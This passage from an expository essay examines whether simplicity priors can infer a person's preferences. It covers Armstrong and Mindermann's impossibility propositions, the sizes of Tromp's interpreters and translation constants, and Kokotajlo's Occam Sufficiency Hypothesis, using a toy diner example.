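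The example assumes that the tokens are part of a universal language, whose remaining tokens make it possible to write any program, and that the programs in the table are the shortest for their accounts. Nobody could verify the second assumption in a real language, because Kolmogorov complexity is not computable and some trick elsewhere in the language might produce one of the accounts with a shorter program. So the example shows that a very small difference in vocabulary can make two languages' results disagree in this way, but not how often this happens with real languages.

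Neither vocabulary is more basic. A speaker of A can define "anti-greedy" as "negate greedy", and a speaker of B can define "greedy" as "negate anti-greedy", each using one extra token. Goodman's emerald example has the same symmetry. "Grue" sounds contrived to someone who starts with "green" and "blue", but someone who starts with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" has to mention a date to define "green". People can also have innocent reasons for preferring either vocabulary. Economists usually write about maximising utility, while control engineers usually write about minimising cost. An engineer designing a small language might well include a token for finding the lowest number in a list and leave out one for the highest.

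An observer who picks A because "greedy" seems the more natural token is relying on a fact about people, which is that they mostly go after what they want. The observer has therefore assumed part of what simplicity was supposed to supply.

A more even-handed designer could include all four tokens. Both accounts would then be 408 bits long, and an observer choosing between them would give them even odds. An assistant with only these two accounts would have no reason to do anything for the diner, since every dish would have an expected reward of zero. This unhelpful tie is also a consequence of the vocabulary.

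Token size also affects the result. With eight bits per token, the lead in A would be 16 bits and the odds would be 65,536 to 1. The observer would be far more confident, even though nothing about the diner or the definitions had changed.

The two accounts so far have been degenerate, but the choice of machine also determines whether the intended account, on which the diner wants to eat healthily but gives in when she is tired, is shorter than its flip. Suppose A also has a token "healthier" for a reward function that gives 1 to fruit and 0 to cake. The intended account uses "greedy" once, for rested evenings, and "healthier" once. The flip needs a "negate" in front of each, which makes it eight bits longer. If B also has a token for the opposite reward function, which gives −1 to fruit and 0 to cake, then on B the intended account is eight bits longer than its flip.

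### A reversal between two existing languages

Something similar happens with languages that logicians designed for other purposes. *Binary Lambda Calculus and Combinatory Logic* (Tromp, 2006) encodes programs in two old systems of logic as strings of bits, to make statements about program length concrete. In the lambda calculus, everything is a function. A program introduces variables, refers back to them and applies functions to one another. In Tromp's code, introducing a variable takes two bits, as does applying a function. Referring to the most recent variable also takes two bits, and each step further back adds one. Combinatory logic has no variables and builds every program from two fixed functions, S and K, which take two bits each, and applications, which take one.

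Both languages can represent "true" as a function that takes two things and returns the first, and "false" as a function that returns the second. In the lambda calculus, "false" is 000010, six bits long. "True" has to refer one step further back, so it is 0000110, seven bits long. Both programs are the shortest possible, because Tromp lists them among the five smallest complete programs in the language. In combinatory logic, K already returns the first of two things, so "true" takes two bits. No single symbol returns the second, so the shortest program for "false" applies S to K and takes five bits.

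"False" is one bit simpler than "true" in the lambda calculus but three bits more complex in combinatory logic. If each extra bit halves a function's weight, "false" is favoured by 2 to 1 in the lambda calculus and "true" by 8 to 1 in combinatory logic. Nobody designed either language to favour truth or falsehood, and the two functions are mirror images, rather like a preference model and its flip. The example shows that ordinary design choices can unintentionally reverse the ranking of close rivals, though we can't infer from it which way a real language would rank two accounts of a person.

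A single addition to a language can also shorten one program considerably. Tromp reports that Chaitin wrote a 2,872-bit program in his own version of the programming language LISP. The program reads a description of one object, then a description of a second object given the first, and outputs the two as a pair. Adding one built-in operation to the language cut the program to 2,104 bits, a saving of 768. Neither version is known to be the shortest possible. Still, if one account of a person could use such an operation and its rival could not, a saving of that size would far outweigh the eight bits in the toy languages.

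### How long real interpreters are

In theory the translation constants a and b can be arbitrarily large, but Kolmogorov guessed in 1965 that reasonable choices of machine would differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands. According to Tromp, Leonid Levin also thought it important, in 1977, to have a measure whose constants relative to other natural measures are at most a few hundred bits. But Levin did not specify a universal machine, so the bits could not be counted.

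Tromp wrote an interpreter for combinatory logic in the lambda calculus and used it to show that complexity measured on his lambda calculus machine is never more than 130 bits above complexity measured on his combinatory logic machine. He calls this the first concrete instance of the invariance theorem. He also states, without proof, that 617 bits are enough in the other direction.

Tromp entered a lambda calculus interpreter in a contest for obscure code. Written in the everyday language C, it takes 650 bytes, or 5,200 bits, but its memory is fixed, so it cannot run every program. IOCCC's *2012/tromp* (2012), the contest's page for the entry, also gives an interpreter for Brainfuck, a deliberately tiny language with eight instructions. This interpreter is written in a version of the lambda calculus that reads and writes bytes, and it takes 893 bits, or 112 bytes with three bits of padding.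 To run a Brainfuck program, one puts these bits before it and a closing bracket after it.

Some other published figures look like translation constants but give the length of a self-interpreter, a program that runs programs written in its own language. That length indicates how wordy the language is. It is not a translation constant, because a machine needs no interpreter for its own programs. The table lists the two kinds of figure separately.

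| Program | Size in bits | Bounds a translation constant? |
|---|---|---|
| Lambda calculus running combinatory logic | 130 | yes |
| Combinatory logic running lambda calculus | 617 | yes, but stated without proof |
| Byte-based lambda calculus running Brainfuck | 893 | yes, apart from the closing bracket |
| C running lambda calculus | 5,200 | roughly, because of the memory limit |
| Lambda calculus running itself | 210 | no |
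| Combinatory logic running itself | 263 | no |
| Brainfuck running itself | 1,269 | no |
| Roger Penrose's universal Turing machine, as encoded for itself | 5,495 | no |

Even the figures in the upper half are only upper bounds. Each is the length of the shortest interpreter found so far, and someone might find a shorter one. Tromp's interpreter for combinatory logic, for example, took 536 bits when he translated it into combinatory logic itself by the standard method. An additional rewriting rule brought it down to 281, a larger set of rules to 275, and a more compact way of expressing repetition to 263. He conjectures, but has not proved, that the lambda calculus version cannot be improved.

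The measured constants fit Kolmogorov's guess fairly well, at least for minimal languages. Two are in the hundreds and one is close to a thousand. The figure for C is higher, but still well below tens of thousands. This is reassuring for his purpose, because 130 or 617 bits hardly matter in the description of a long novel.

The constants a and b are large compared with the gap between a model and its flip. For the lambda calculus and combinatory logic, a + b is at most 747 bits. On these figures, we can be sure that the two machines agree about which of two models is simpler only if one leads by more than 747 bits, or prior odds of about 10^225 to 1. In the toy languages, a model led its flip by eight bits. A language in which negation takes more bits to express might increase that lead to twenty or fifty, still far too little for the theorem to guarantee that the machines agree.

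Kolmogorov knew his measure had this limit, and wrote that the theory was meant for quantities of information so large that the constant is negligible beside them. His example of a question too small to be meaningful was how much information the sequence 0110 conveys about the sequence 1100. The question of whether two minus signs make an account of a person simpler or more complicated is about as small. Müller notes that artificial intelligence and physics also often deal with strings too short for the constant to be negligible.

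### How far actual shifts fall below the bound

A translation constant is a worst-case bound, because an interpreter must handle every program written for the other machine, including those that use its most awkward features. For a particular object, rewriting the program directly for the new machine often gives a shorter description than using an interpreter. Switching from the lambda calculus to combinatory logic therefore need not change the gap between two accounts of the diner by hundreds of bits.

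The bound would allow the gap between "true" and "false" to move by as much as 747 bits between Tromp's two languages, but it moved by four, from one bit in favour of "false" to three in favour of "true". In the toy languages the gap moved by 16 bits, from eight on one side to eight on the other. It could not have moved further for any pair and its flip, because in both languages two "negate" tokens are enough to turn either one into the other. A full interpreter between A and B would have to be at least eight bits long in each direction, because each language makes the other's favoured account eight bits longer. It would probably be much longer, because it would have to recognise every token of the other language and replace the two that differ.

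The change in the gap between two models reaches the bound only if one model becomes longer by the full length of one interpreter and its rival becomes shorter by the full length of the other. Müller's machine comes close, but only because it stores one model whole and gives no other program access to it. Between everyday languages, the lengths of two accounts of the same person would tend to change together, because both accounts contain the policy or something equivalent to it. If a new language needs 300 more bits to describe how the diner behaves, it probably needs about 300 more for each account, and those bits cancel out of the gap.

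We therefore can't use interpreter sizes to determine how an actual change of machine would affect two particular accounts. That would require the shortest programs for both accounts on both machines, and a search can only give upper bounds on their lengths. But a shift far smaller than the worst case can still reverse the ranking. If one account leads another by eight bits, a nine-bit shift in the other's favor is enough.

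## The view that every reasonable machine favours the wrong models

One can easily construct a language that stores the diner's intended pair in a single bit, and in that language Occam's razor picks the right account of her. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by defining a class of reasonable ones. They prove that in every reasonable language the degenerate pairs are nearly as simple as any pair that fits a person's behaviour, and that any pair is about as simple as its sign-flipped partner. On this view, the choice among reasonable languages hardly matters, because simplicity doesn't single out the intended pair in any of them.

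### Operations that build the rivals

Armstrong and Mindermann start from six *basic operations* on planners, reward functions and policies:

- f_1(p) = (p, 0) pairs a planner with the reward function that is zero everywhere;
- f_2(R) = (p_g, R) pairs a reward function with the greedy planner;
- f_3(p, R) = p(R) applies a planner to a reward function, which gives a policy;
- f_4(p, R) = (−p, −R) negates both halves of a pair;
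- f_5(π) = p_π turns a policy into the planner that always returns it;
- f_6(π) = R_π turns a policy into the reward function that rewards whatever it prescribes.

Suppose we have a program for the diner's intended pair. Applying f_3 to the pair gives her policy. f_6 turns the policy into a reward function that rewards every order she places, and f_2 adds the greedy planner. In the resulting pair, she wants whatever she orders. None of these steps needs any information about the diner beyond what the original program contains.

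Four such chains, which Armstrong and Mindermann call F_1 to F_4, lead from any pair compatible with π to one of its rivals:

| Composite operation | Basic operations, in order | Result |
|---|---|---|
| F_1 | f_3, f_5, f_1 | (p_π, 0): wants nothing, acts by rote |
| F_2 | f_3, f_6, f_2 | (p_g, R_π): wants whatever she takes |
| F_3 | f_3, f_6, f_2, f_4 | (−p_g, −R_π): wants to avoid whatever she takes |
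| F_4 | f_4 | (−p, −R): the sign-flipped pair |

The *F-complexity* of a language U is the largest number of bits that any of the four ever adds to any pair:

max over all (p, R) and all F_i of K_U(F_i(p, R)) − K_U(p, R).

This number is never negative. Applying F_4 twice restores the original pair, so if F_4 makes a pair simpler, it makes the flipped pair more complex by the same amount.

A language is *c-reasonable* if its F-complexity is at most c. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language reasonable if it is c-reasonable for a c that "we feel is intuitively low enough".

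This approach resembles one that Hutter (2009) suggested in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* for the general problem of finding natural universal machines, which he considered the most important in the field and probably also the hardest. He proposed a more moderate approach: define classes of machines by their properties, then show that some machine belongs to all the classes. Six years later, Leike and Hutter still saw no answer to the general problem. The c-reasonable languages form a class of the kind Hutter described, and their defining property is easy to state.

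### The proofs

With these definitions, both results take only a few lines to prove. Let U be a c-reasonable language, and let m be the complexity of the simplest pair compatible with π. Applying F_1 to this simplest pair gives (p_π, 0) and adds at most c bits, so

m ≤ K_U(p_π, 0) ≤ m + c.

The lower bound holds because (p_π, 0) is compatible with π, and no compatible pair is simpler than m. Using F_2 and F_3 in place of F_1 gives the same bounds for (p_g, R_π) and (−p_g, −R_π). All three degenerate pairs are therefore within c bits of the minimum, which is Armstrong and Mindermann's Proposition 7.

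Proposition 8 concerns sign flips. Since F_4 adds at most c bits to any pair,

K_U(−p, −R) ≤ K_U(p, R) + c.

Applying F_4 to (−p, −R) restores (p, R) and again adds at most c bits, so K_U(p, R) ≤ K_U(−p, −R) + c. The two complexities therefore differ by at most c.

In an informal version of the result, Armstrong describes complexity as shifting between the planner and the reward function. In (p_π, 0), all the information about the person is in the planner, while in (p_g, R_π) it is all in the reward function. He finds it puzzling that the pair's total complexity does not seem to rise during these shifts.

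Armstrong and Mindermann's draft *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy* (2018) states the theorem in a more cumbersome form. It assumes a single constant C large enough to satisfy the following bounds. Describing a pair takes at most C bits more than describing its two halves separately. The greedy planner and the zero reward function each fit into C bits, and p_π and R_π each need at most C bits more than the policy. Negating a pair adds at most C bits. Together, these bounds imply that no degenerate pair needs more than K_U(π) + 4C bits. At most 2^(K_U(π) + 4C) programs are that length or shorter, so the degenerate pairs are among the simplest in any sufficiently large collection of compatible pairs.

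A conference referee for Armstrong and Mindermann's paper was not impressed by this count, which grows exponentially with C. C might be large because it has to satisfy every inequality at once, so the referee asked for an upper bound on it. The final version avoids the count by comparing the degenerate pairs directly with the simplest compatible pair, but it does not give an upper bound on c for any language.

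### Measures that count running time

Kolmogorov complexity does not count a program's running time. A measure that did might penalise the degenerate pairs, because some of them are very slow. The greedy planner has to look up the reward of every available action to find the highest one under R_π, and each lookup runs the whole policy once. With a thousand available actions, it runs the policy a thousand times to make one decision.

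In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann consider two measures of this kind. Let α be a program for the planner, β a program for the reward function, and t the number of steps it takes to run α on β. Then

Kt_U(p, R) = min { |α| + |β| + log t },

KT_U(p, R) = min { |α| + |β| + t }.

Proposition 7 still holds for (p_π, 0) on both measures (Proposition 10). The planner p_π does not use its input, so running it takes about as long as running the policy alone.

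The greedy pair is harder to defend. A thousandfold increase in running time adds only about ten bits under Kt, but KT adds one bit for every extra step. If the policy takes a million steps, running it 999 more times adds 999 million bits under KT.

Armstrong and Mindermann avoid this extra running time by letting planners read the source code of reward functions. They write R_π as a standard wrapper around the policy program, which runs the policy and returns 1 if the action matches and 0 if it does not. They then modify the greedy planner so that it first checks whether the reward program has exactly this form. If so, it extracts the policy program, runs it once and returns the result. Otherwise it searches through the actions as usual. Both versions of the planner choose the same action for every reward function, but on R_π the new one is nearly as fast as the policy itself. The same method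 works for (−p_g, −R_π). The proof is only a sketch, and for these two pairs it assumes that planners can read source code.

Proposition 10 does not cover the sign-flipped partner of an arbitrary pair, but we can estimate how much a flip would add to the complexity. Each time the planner looks up a reward, the program has to change the reward's sign twice. This adds at most a few bits under Kt. Under KT, a planner that looks up a million rewards would need millions of extra steps, unless it too could detect the two minus signs in the source code and cancel them.

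Other proposals restrict only one half of the pair. Limiting the complexity of the reward function doesn't exclude (p_π, 0), which has the simplest reward function possible, and limiting the complexity of the planner doesn't exclude (p_g, R_π). Some people suggested to Armstrong and Mindermann that the planner and the reward function should be about equally complex. This rules out the standard degenerate pairs but allows mixtures of them. In one such mixture, the diner acts by rote on weekdays, and at weekends she wants whatever she takes. One can divide the complexity between planner and reward function in any proportion by moving the boundary between the two kinds of day.

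Armstrong and Mindermann suspect that similar tricks would defeat many other measures. Rohin Shah, introducing a repost of Armstrong's essay, is more cautious about extending the result to machine learning, where designers add a penalty, called regularisation, to discourage overcomplicated models. He finds the proof suggestive but notes that it is specific to Kolmogorov complexity and does not clearly apply to arbitrary penalties.

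### Which languages the definition excludes

Every universal machine is c-reasonable for some c. Take any of the four composite operations, and imagine a computer V that reads a program for U, runs it to get a pair, applies the operation and prints the result. If s is the interpreter that lets U run V's programs, then

K_U(F_i(p, R)) ≤ K_U(p, R) + |s|.

The string s does not depend on the pair, so the F-complexity of U is at most the length of the longest of the four strings. The propositions therefore apply to every universal machine, but they matter in practice only when c is small.

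Müller's one-bit machine fails this test badly. Because no other program can use the stored pair, F_4 adds 999,992 bits to it, and the machine is not c-reasonable for any smaller c. If we repaired this by adding a short instruction that lets any program call up the pair, the flip would need only that instruction and two negations. A program for (p_g, R_π) could call up the pair, compute the policy from it and add a few more instructions. The intended pair would still be very short, but the competing pairs would be too, so it would lose most of its advantage.

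The definition may assume what it is supposed to prove. Armstrong and Mindermann chose operations that lead to the degenerate pairs, defined a reasonable language as one in which those operations have short descriptions, and concluded that the degenerate pairs have short descriptions too. Anyone who doubts the conclusion can doubt that real languages have a small c. The propositions take c as given, so they can't show that it is small.

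Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the basic operations are short in any language a programmer would want to use. Appending a zero reward function is trivial. In most standard languages, the greedy planner needs only a loop over the actions and a comparison with the best reward so far. Applying a planner to a reward function is simple because planners are designed to take reward functions as input. The remaining operations involve changing signs or checking whether an action matches a policy.

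I find this defence persuasive as far as it goes. The definition doesn't refer to the diner or to what people want, and it requires the operations to be simple on every pair, including pairs that describe nobody. Programmers also need loops, comparisons, minus signs and reusable programs for unrelated work, such as payroll software. So we can call a language reasonable without first deciding which account of the diner is right.

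However, the definition limits only the complexity of the degenerate pairs and sets no minimum for the intended pair. A language could satisfy it by having short basic operations and also contain a short instruction that turns a policy into a sensible account of the person's wants and biases. The intended pair might then be as simple as the degenerate ones or simpler. Armstrong and Mindermann argue separately that the intended pair is more complex because it has to record the person's biases. Without that argument, Propositions 7 and 8 show that the wrong models are at worst slightly more complex than the simplest one, but not that they are simpler than the intended pair.

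### How small c might be

The toy languages A and B illustrate what a small c looks like. Add three four-bit tokens to each: "apply", which applies a planner to a reward function; "constant", which turns a policy into the planner that always returns it; and "zero", for the zero reward function. Suppose also that the shortest program for a pair always consists of a program for the planner followed by one for the reward function. The composites then add at most the following numbers of bits:

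| Composite operation | Bits added in A | Bits added in B |
|---|---|---|
| F_1 | 12 | 12 |
| F_2 | 12 | 20 |
| F_3 | 20 | 12 |
| F_4 | 8 | 8 |

In A, for example, F_3 puts five tokens ("negate, greedy, negate, match, apply") in front of the original pair. Both languages are therefore c-reasonable with c = 20.

Real languages are wordier. Armstrong and Mindermann's draft gives pseudo-code for the greedy planner and R_π that totals a little over a hundred characters, or about 900 bits at eight bits per character. Shorter names would cut this roughly in half, and a compact encoding would reduce it further. This estimate indicates scale, but it does not bound the F-complexity of any actual language.

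Published constants for comparable operations are also fairly large. Bauwens, Kozachinskiy and Shen (2025), in *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?*, report that Tromp proved for his own compact language that

K(x, y) ≤ K(x) + K(y | x*) + 1876,

where x* is the shortest program for x and the middle term is the length of the shortest program for y given x*. So 1,876 bits are enough to combine the two descriptions into a description of the pair. This is a more demanding task than changing two signs, and the figure is an upper bound, but the language was designed to be concise.

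Bauwens and colleagues suggest much larger translation constants for everyday programming languages, from 10,000 to 100,000 bits, because interpreters for languages such as Pascal once fitted into several kilobytes. A basic operation should take far fewer bits, because it needs a few lines of code rather than an implementation of an entire language.

A language that is easy to translate into a c-reasonable one and back is nearly as reasonable itself. One can translate the pair, apply the operation in the other language and translate the result back, which adds at most the combined length of the two interpreters. By Tromp's figures, the F-complexities of his lambda calculus and combinatory logic machines therefore differ by at most 747 bits. If one of them had a c of 30, we would know only that the other's was at most 777.

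Whether such numbers are small depends on how they are used. Bauwens and colleagues quote Levin's remark that complexity often appears in the exponent of an important expression, in which case an acceptable constant is only tens of bits. He added that reducing the arbitrariness to a few bits would require a very explicit idea of which complexity measures are natural, which is hard to achieve.

Bauwens and colleagues give the example of 1,000 supposedly fair coin tosses that all come up tails. Every sequence of 1,000 fair tosses is equally improbable, so improbability alone doesn't explain why this one is suspicious. One answer is that it is also simple. Multiplying a sequence's probability by 2 to the power of its complexity gives a measure of the evidence that the coin is unfair, with smaller values meaning stronger evidence. An error of 20 bits in the complexity changes the result by a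 factor of about a million. Bauwens and colleagues conclude that no particular complexity function could realistically give courts a formal standard of statistical proof.

The simplicity prior has complexity in the exponent too. Armstrong and Mindermann call two pairs comparable in complexity if they differ by at most c bits, but if c is 20, one pair can still be about a million times as probable as the other under this prior.

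### How far the intended pair can lead

Two consequences follow from the propositions, although Armstrong and Mindermann do not draw them. The first is that the choice of machine can still determine the ranking within the band of c bits. Language A favours the account on which the diner wants what she takes over the account on which she wants to avoid it, by 256 to 1, and language B ranks them the other way round. Both languages satisfy the definition with c = 20, which would allow a much larger disagreement. Observers who use only reasonable languages can therefore still disagree about what the diner wants, even when the only candidates are degenerate pairs.

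The other consequence is a limit on how strongly any c-reasonable language can favour the intended pair. Each degenerate pair d is at most c bits more complex than any compatible pair, and the intended pair (p_h, R_h) is compatible. So

K_U(d) − K_U(p_h, R_h) ≤ c.

The left-hand side is the intended pair's lead over d. Proposition 8 gives the same limit for its lead over its own flip. For the diner, with four rivals to the intended account, the intended account can have at most these odds against any one of them and this share of the probability among all five:

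| c | Highest possible odds against one rival | Highest possible share among the five accounts |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 to 1 | 67% |
| 10 | 1,024 to 1 | 99.6% |
| 20 | about a million to 1 | 99.9996% |

The limit is severe only when c is very small. In a language where each composite operation added at most three bits, no observer could be more than two-thirds sure of the intended account. With c = 20, which is small for a real language, the propositions don't rule out near-certainty, though they don't show that any language allows it.

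Averaging over several languages does not raise the limit on how strongly a simplicity prior can favour the intended pair. In each c-reasonable language, a degenerate pair has at least 2^(−c) times the weight of the intended pair, so the same is true of any weighted average of those languages' simplicity priors. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) describes a predictor that spreads its credence over universal machines as well as over hypotheses. If the spread includes every universal machine, the possible priors over data are the same as those available to Solomonoff's predictor, so averaging does not avoid the choice of a prior.

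There is no corresponding limit on how much shorter a degenerate pair's description can be than the intended pair's, even in a language with a very small c, because none of the basic operations produces the intended pair from the policy. If the diner's biases took 5,000 bits to describe beyond what can be inferred from her policy, the intended pair's description could be thousands of bits longer. The gap depends on how much information an account of her wants and biases contains beyond a description of what she does.

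## Whether the intended model could still be the simplest

Propositions 7 and 8 leave open whether the intended pair is much more complex than the simplest compatible pair or is itself the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann believe it is much more complex. Their Conjecture 9 is that, in a reasonable language, a reasonable account of a human being is not close to the simplest pair that fits the person's behaviour. The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo replied that their arguments do not show this, and that the intended pair may be the simplest.

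### Three arguments for the conjecture

The first argument, which Armstrong had made informally before the paper, is that the intended pair has to quantify every bias. The pair determines how far each of a person's actions falls short of what would have served them best, so it includes every bias and every failure to think far enough ahead. Psychologists have recorded hundreds of biases. Neither the account on which someone acts by rote nor the one on which they want whatever they take contains any of them.

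The second is that the intended pair depends on judgements that people happen to make. Someone may pay more for chocolate after seeing a large irrelevant number, and also when the chocolate tastes better. Armstrong points out that most people would call the first a bias and the second a preference, but in the policy both are just things that raise the price. A program for the intended pair has to include some way of distinguishing them.

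The third argument is that philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to infer what people want from their behaviour, and nobody has found one.

In their draft, Armstrong and Mindermann turned the first argument into a conditional theorem. They measure a person's mistakes with what can be called the *bias function*:

δ(s) = R(s, π(s)) − max_a R(s, a).

δ is zero where the person takes the action with the highest immediate reward and negative elsewhere. On the diner's intended account, δ is −1 when she is tired and 0 when she is rested, but on the degenerate accounts it is constant.

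A short program can compute both the policy and δ from any compatible pair. So if C is the draft's constant for short operations,

K_U(p_h, R_h) ≥ K_U(π, δ) − C,

where δ is the bias function of the intended pair. Now assume that describing δ along with the policy takes over 5C bits more than describing the policy alone. The intended pair then needs more than K_U(π) + 4C bits, and no degenerate pair needs that many.

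The proof is sound, but its result depends almost entirely on the assumption. A referee of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper called the assumption strong and unjustified, and thought they had chosen the number 5 to make the proof work, but later found the explanation in their response convincing. They concede in the draft that a simple way of getting from the policy to δ would undermine the theorem.

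### The Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis

Kokotajlo's alternative, the Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis, is that the intended pair happens to be the simplest way to generate the policy. If so, the shortest program for the diner's behaviour would compute what she wants and how she pursues it, then apply the second to the first.

This is consistent with everything Armstrong and Mindermann prove. They build each degenerate pair from the policy, so if, as hypothesised, the shortest description of the policy already contains the intended pair, the degenerate pairs contain it too, plus a few extra instructions. One commenter objected that with enough behaviour the rote account must end up much more complex, because a list of a million choices is far longer than a description of a goal. Kokotajlo answered that the rote account can compute the choices from the goal instead of listing them, and then assign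 her no goal.

Suppose that in the toy language A, the shortest program for the diner's policy is 400 bits. If the hypothesis is true, this program consists of the four-bit token "apply" and a 396-bit program for the intended pair. The table compares this with a case in which the shortest program doesn't use the intended pair, and her wants and biases take another 5,000 bits to describe.

| Account of the diner | Bits if the hypothesis is true | Bits if wants and biases take 5,000 more |
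|---|---|---|
| Intended: wants to eat healthily, gives in when tired | 396 | 5,400 |
| Its sign-flipped partner | 404 | 5,408 |
| Wants whatever she takes | 408 | 408 |
| Wants nothing, acts by rote | 408 | 408 |
| Wants to avoid whatever she takes | 416 | 416 |

In the middle column, an observer choosing among the five accounts would be 99.6% sure of the intended one. In the right-hand column, the intended pair trails by almost 5,000 bits, so the observer would give it practically no chance.

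Kokotajlo replies to the first argument that the intended pair can be very complex and still be the simplest available. A person's behaviour comes from a large, messy brain in a varied environment, so any description of it will be long. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore need to show that some other description is shorter.

He also accepts that the intended pair contains more information than the policy, but denies that it must therefore be more complex. Every program that generates a policy, including the shortest, contains information that the policy lacks, such as how the program is organised. He replies to the third argument that physics is also unfinished, yet few people conclude from this that Occam's razor is unsuited to physics.

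There is some reason to take the hypothesis seriously. Armstrong and Mindermann themselves note in their draft that a reward function usually describes a task much more succinctly than a policy does, especially when the task requires planning. Someone who knows that a chess player wants to win can predict thousands of moves from that goal and a description of how well the player thinks. How much shorter the description becomes depends on how much behaviour there is to explain. The diner's original policy has two lines, and "cake if tired, fruit if rested" is probably shorter than any account of her wants. If her policy also covered a thousand menus, using a ranking of dishes by healthiness would begin to shorten the description.

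Kokotajlo does not believe the hypothesis, but he claims that the paper's arguments are very weak evidence against it. He expects better theories of the brain to describe behaviour using many components that don't divide neatly into a planner and a reward function. People would then have to argue about which components an assistant should serve and which it should correct. A commenter went further and wrote that it would be astonishing if people had a reward function in their heads that drove their behaviour.

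Kokotajlo also worries about very short programs that have nothing to do with the person. A universe with simple laws might give rise to beings who write out the person's policy in giant flaming letters. A program that runs this universe until the letters appear and reads them could be shorter than any program that describes the person's mind. He suggests that a measure that counts running time might avoid this. Armstrong replied that the degenerate pairs are still simple by such measures. Kokotajlo accepted that, but the intended pair might still be the simplest by those measures.

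### Whether the mistakes follow from the behaviour

Armstrong defended the conjecture in the comments with an analogy. Two files are each compressed as far as possible. The first unpacks into a picture, and the second unpacks into the same picture and another large, complicated one. The second file must be larger if the two pictures are at least slightly independent. The first picture stands for the policy and the second for the bias function. A program for a degenerate pair produces the policy and a blank second picture, while a program for the intended pair produces both pictures in full.

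Kokotajlo objected that this begs the question. If the hypothesis is true, the compressed intended pair is about the same size as the compressed policy, so the second picture adds almost nothing. Armstrong agreed that there might be a simple way to construct the bias function from the policy. But he thought that anyone claiming this has to support it, and that the failure to find one so far is evidence against it.

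They agree on the logic here and disagree only about how many bits it takes to get from the shortest description of someone's behaviour to a list of their mistakes. Armstrong adds a way to think about the size of this number. Suppose that n programs generate the policy and are no longer than the shortest program that generates both the policy and the bias function. That shortest program is one of the n, so log₂ n bits are enough to pick it out, or ten bits if n is a thousand. For the intended pair to be nearly the simplest, someone's mistakes must therefore follow from their behaviour with very little added information.

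The long failure to find a short route is less informative than Armstrong suggests. It is good evidence that no quick route exists but much weaker evidence that no short one does, because program length takes no account of running time. On Kokotajlo's hypothesis, one route takes only a few lines to write down: run every program of the right length in parallel until one produces the policy, then remove that program's final step, which applies the planner to the reward function. Even for a policy of ten million bits, stating the right length takes only about fifty bits. But no computer could finish the search, so economists would not have stumbled on the result.

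The diner's case is too simple to settle the matter, but it shows how a short rule might turn a policy into the intended bias function. The rule "every cake is a lapse" does this for her policy, but the rule "every fruit is a lapse" is equally short and produces the bias function of the sign-flipped pair. The list of mistakes can therefore take very few extra bits to specify once the behaviour is known, even though the behaviour doesn't show which choices are the mistakes.

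### The comparison with physics

Kokotajlo thinks the paper's argument would prove too much. Physicists explain the sequence of events in the world, E, by laws L and initial conditions C, with L(C) = E. This has the same form as p(R) = π, and one can construct degenerate pairs in the same way. The initial conditions could be a void and the only law "E happens", or the initial conditions could be all of E and the laws could do nothing. Both pairs are at most slightly more complex than the simplest pair. The true laws are complicated, they contain information that the events don't, and physicists have not finished finding them. If the three arguments were good, he says, they would show that Occam's razor can't find the laws of physics, which most philosophers of science would not accept.

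Armstrong answered that physicists want to predict what happens, including what would happen under other conditions. The equivalent in preference inference is finding the policy, and he never doubted that simplicity helps with that. Separating the policy into what someone wants and how rationally they pursue it is a further step. He proposed a test in which physicists and an observer of a person both have unlimited data and perfect reasoning. The physicists could solve their problem, but the observer would still have to decide what the person wants.

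But Kokotajlo pointed out that physicists sometimes need the division between laws and conditions. To work out whether missiles would have been launched if somebody had posted the launch codes online, they change the conditions and keep the laws. If the only law is "E happens", posting the codes would have made no difference. Another commenter suggested that a predictor could answer such questions without the division, by adding the imagined event to the record and forecasting what comes next.

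A different commenter identified what seems to be the most important difference between physical laws and planners. Physical laws turn one state of the world into the next, so the world's history contains an enormous number of examples of the same laws acting on different inputs. An observer sees a person's planner work with only one reward function, and never sees that reward function. To learn how the diner's planner works, the observer would need to see it pursue other goals. The planner does guide her through many situations, so a compact description of it may still save bits, but her reward function is the same in all of them.

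The physics comparison therefore supports Kokotajlo's narrower claim that something can be complicated, informative and hard to find and still be the simplest explanation. But the comparison gives little reason to think that the intended pair is the simplest.

### Many accounts of similar length

The commenter who doubted that people have reward functions in their heads also argued that a large number, N, of the ways to split a policy into a planner and a reward function are about as complex as the correct one. If correctness has no special connection with simplicity, the chance that the correct pair is the simplest is about 1/N, which is close to zero.

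Kokotajlo replied that theories with similar complexity need not be equally complex. Any theory T can be turned into a theory T* by adding a small twist, but a search for the simplest theory will not select T*, because T* contains both T and the twist. If twisted theories were a serious problem, Occam's razor would fail everywhere.

This works against rivals that are modified versions of the intended pair, but some rivals are not. Suppose that, over a thousand menus, the diner always takes the healthiest dish when she is rested and the sweetest when she is tired. On one account, she wants healthy food, and her planner picks the sweetest dish regardless of reward when she is tired. On the other, she wants sweet food, and her planner picks the healthiest dish regardless of reward when she is rested, perhaps because of her doctor's advice. The two accounts use the same rankings and the same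 kind of planner, with the roles of the rankings exchanged. They are about equally long, and neither is a modified version of the other. An assistant acting on the first account would hide the cake when she was tired, while one acting on the second would bring it more often.

A search for the shortest program could find the rule and still not show which ranking expresses what she wants. If the language had a slightly shorter word for "healthiest" than for "sweetest", the search would choose "healthiest" for that reason alone.

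Kokotajlo gives a fair example of how people seem to use something like Occam's razor to infer preferences. Someone claims to care about the poor but gives little, does so conspicuously and chooses ineffective charities. We can suppose that he cares and add a separate excuse for each of these facts, or suppose that he wants other people to think he cares. The second account is much simpler, and many of us would believe it for that reason. However, both accounts assume that he pursues his wants fairly sensibly, so the example doesn't test whether simplicity alone would reject a perverse planner.

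### What a change of machine could alter

Kokotajlo's hypothesis can be true in one language and false in another. In the toy language B, the lengths in the middle column are swapped for the first two accounts, with 404 bits for the intended pair and 396 for its flip. The shortest program for the diner's policy in B uses the flipped pair. Kokotajlo's reply about twisted theories has the same weakness, because the flip is a twist on the intended pair in A, but the reverse is true in B.

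The intended pair's leads in that column (8, 12, 12 and 20 bits) are the largest that A allows. If the hypothesis is true in some everyday language, the lead over the flip is probably about the length of two minus signs, which is too small for the invariance theorem to guarantee that it survives a change of language. The lead might well survive anyway if both languages have the same words for maximising and for ordinary goals, but that would be due to their vocabularies, not the theorem.

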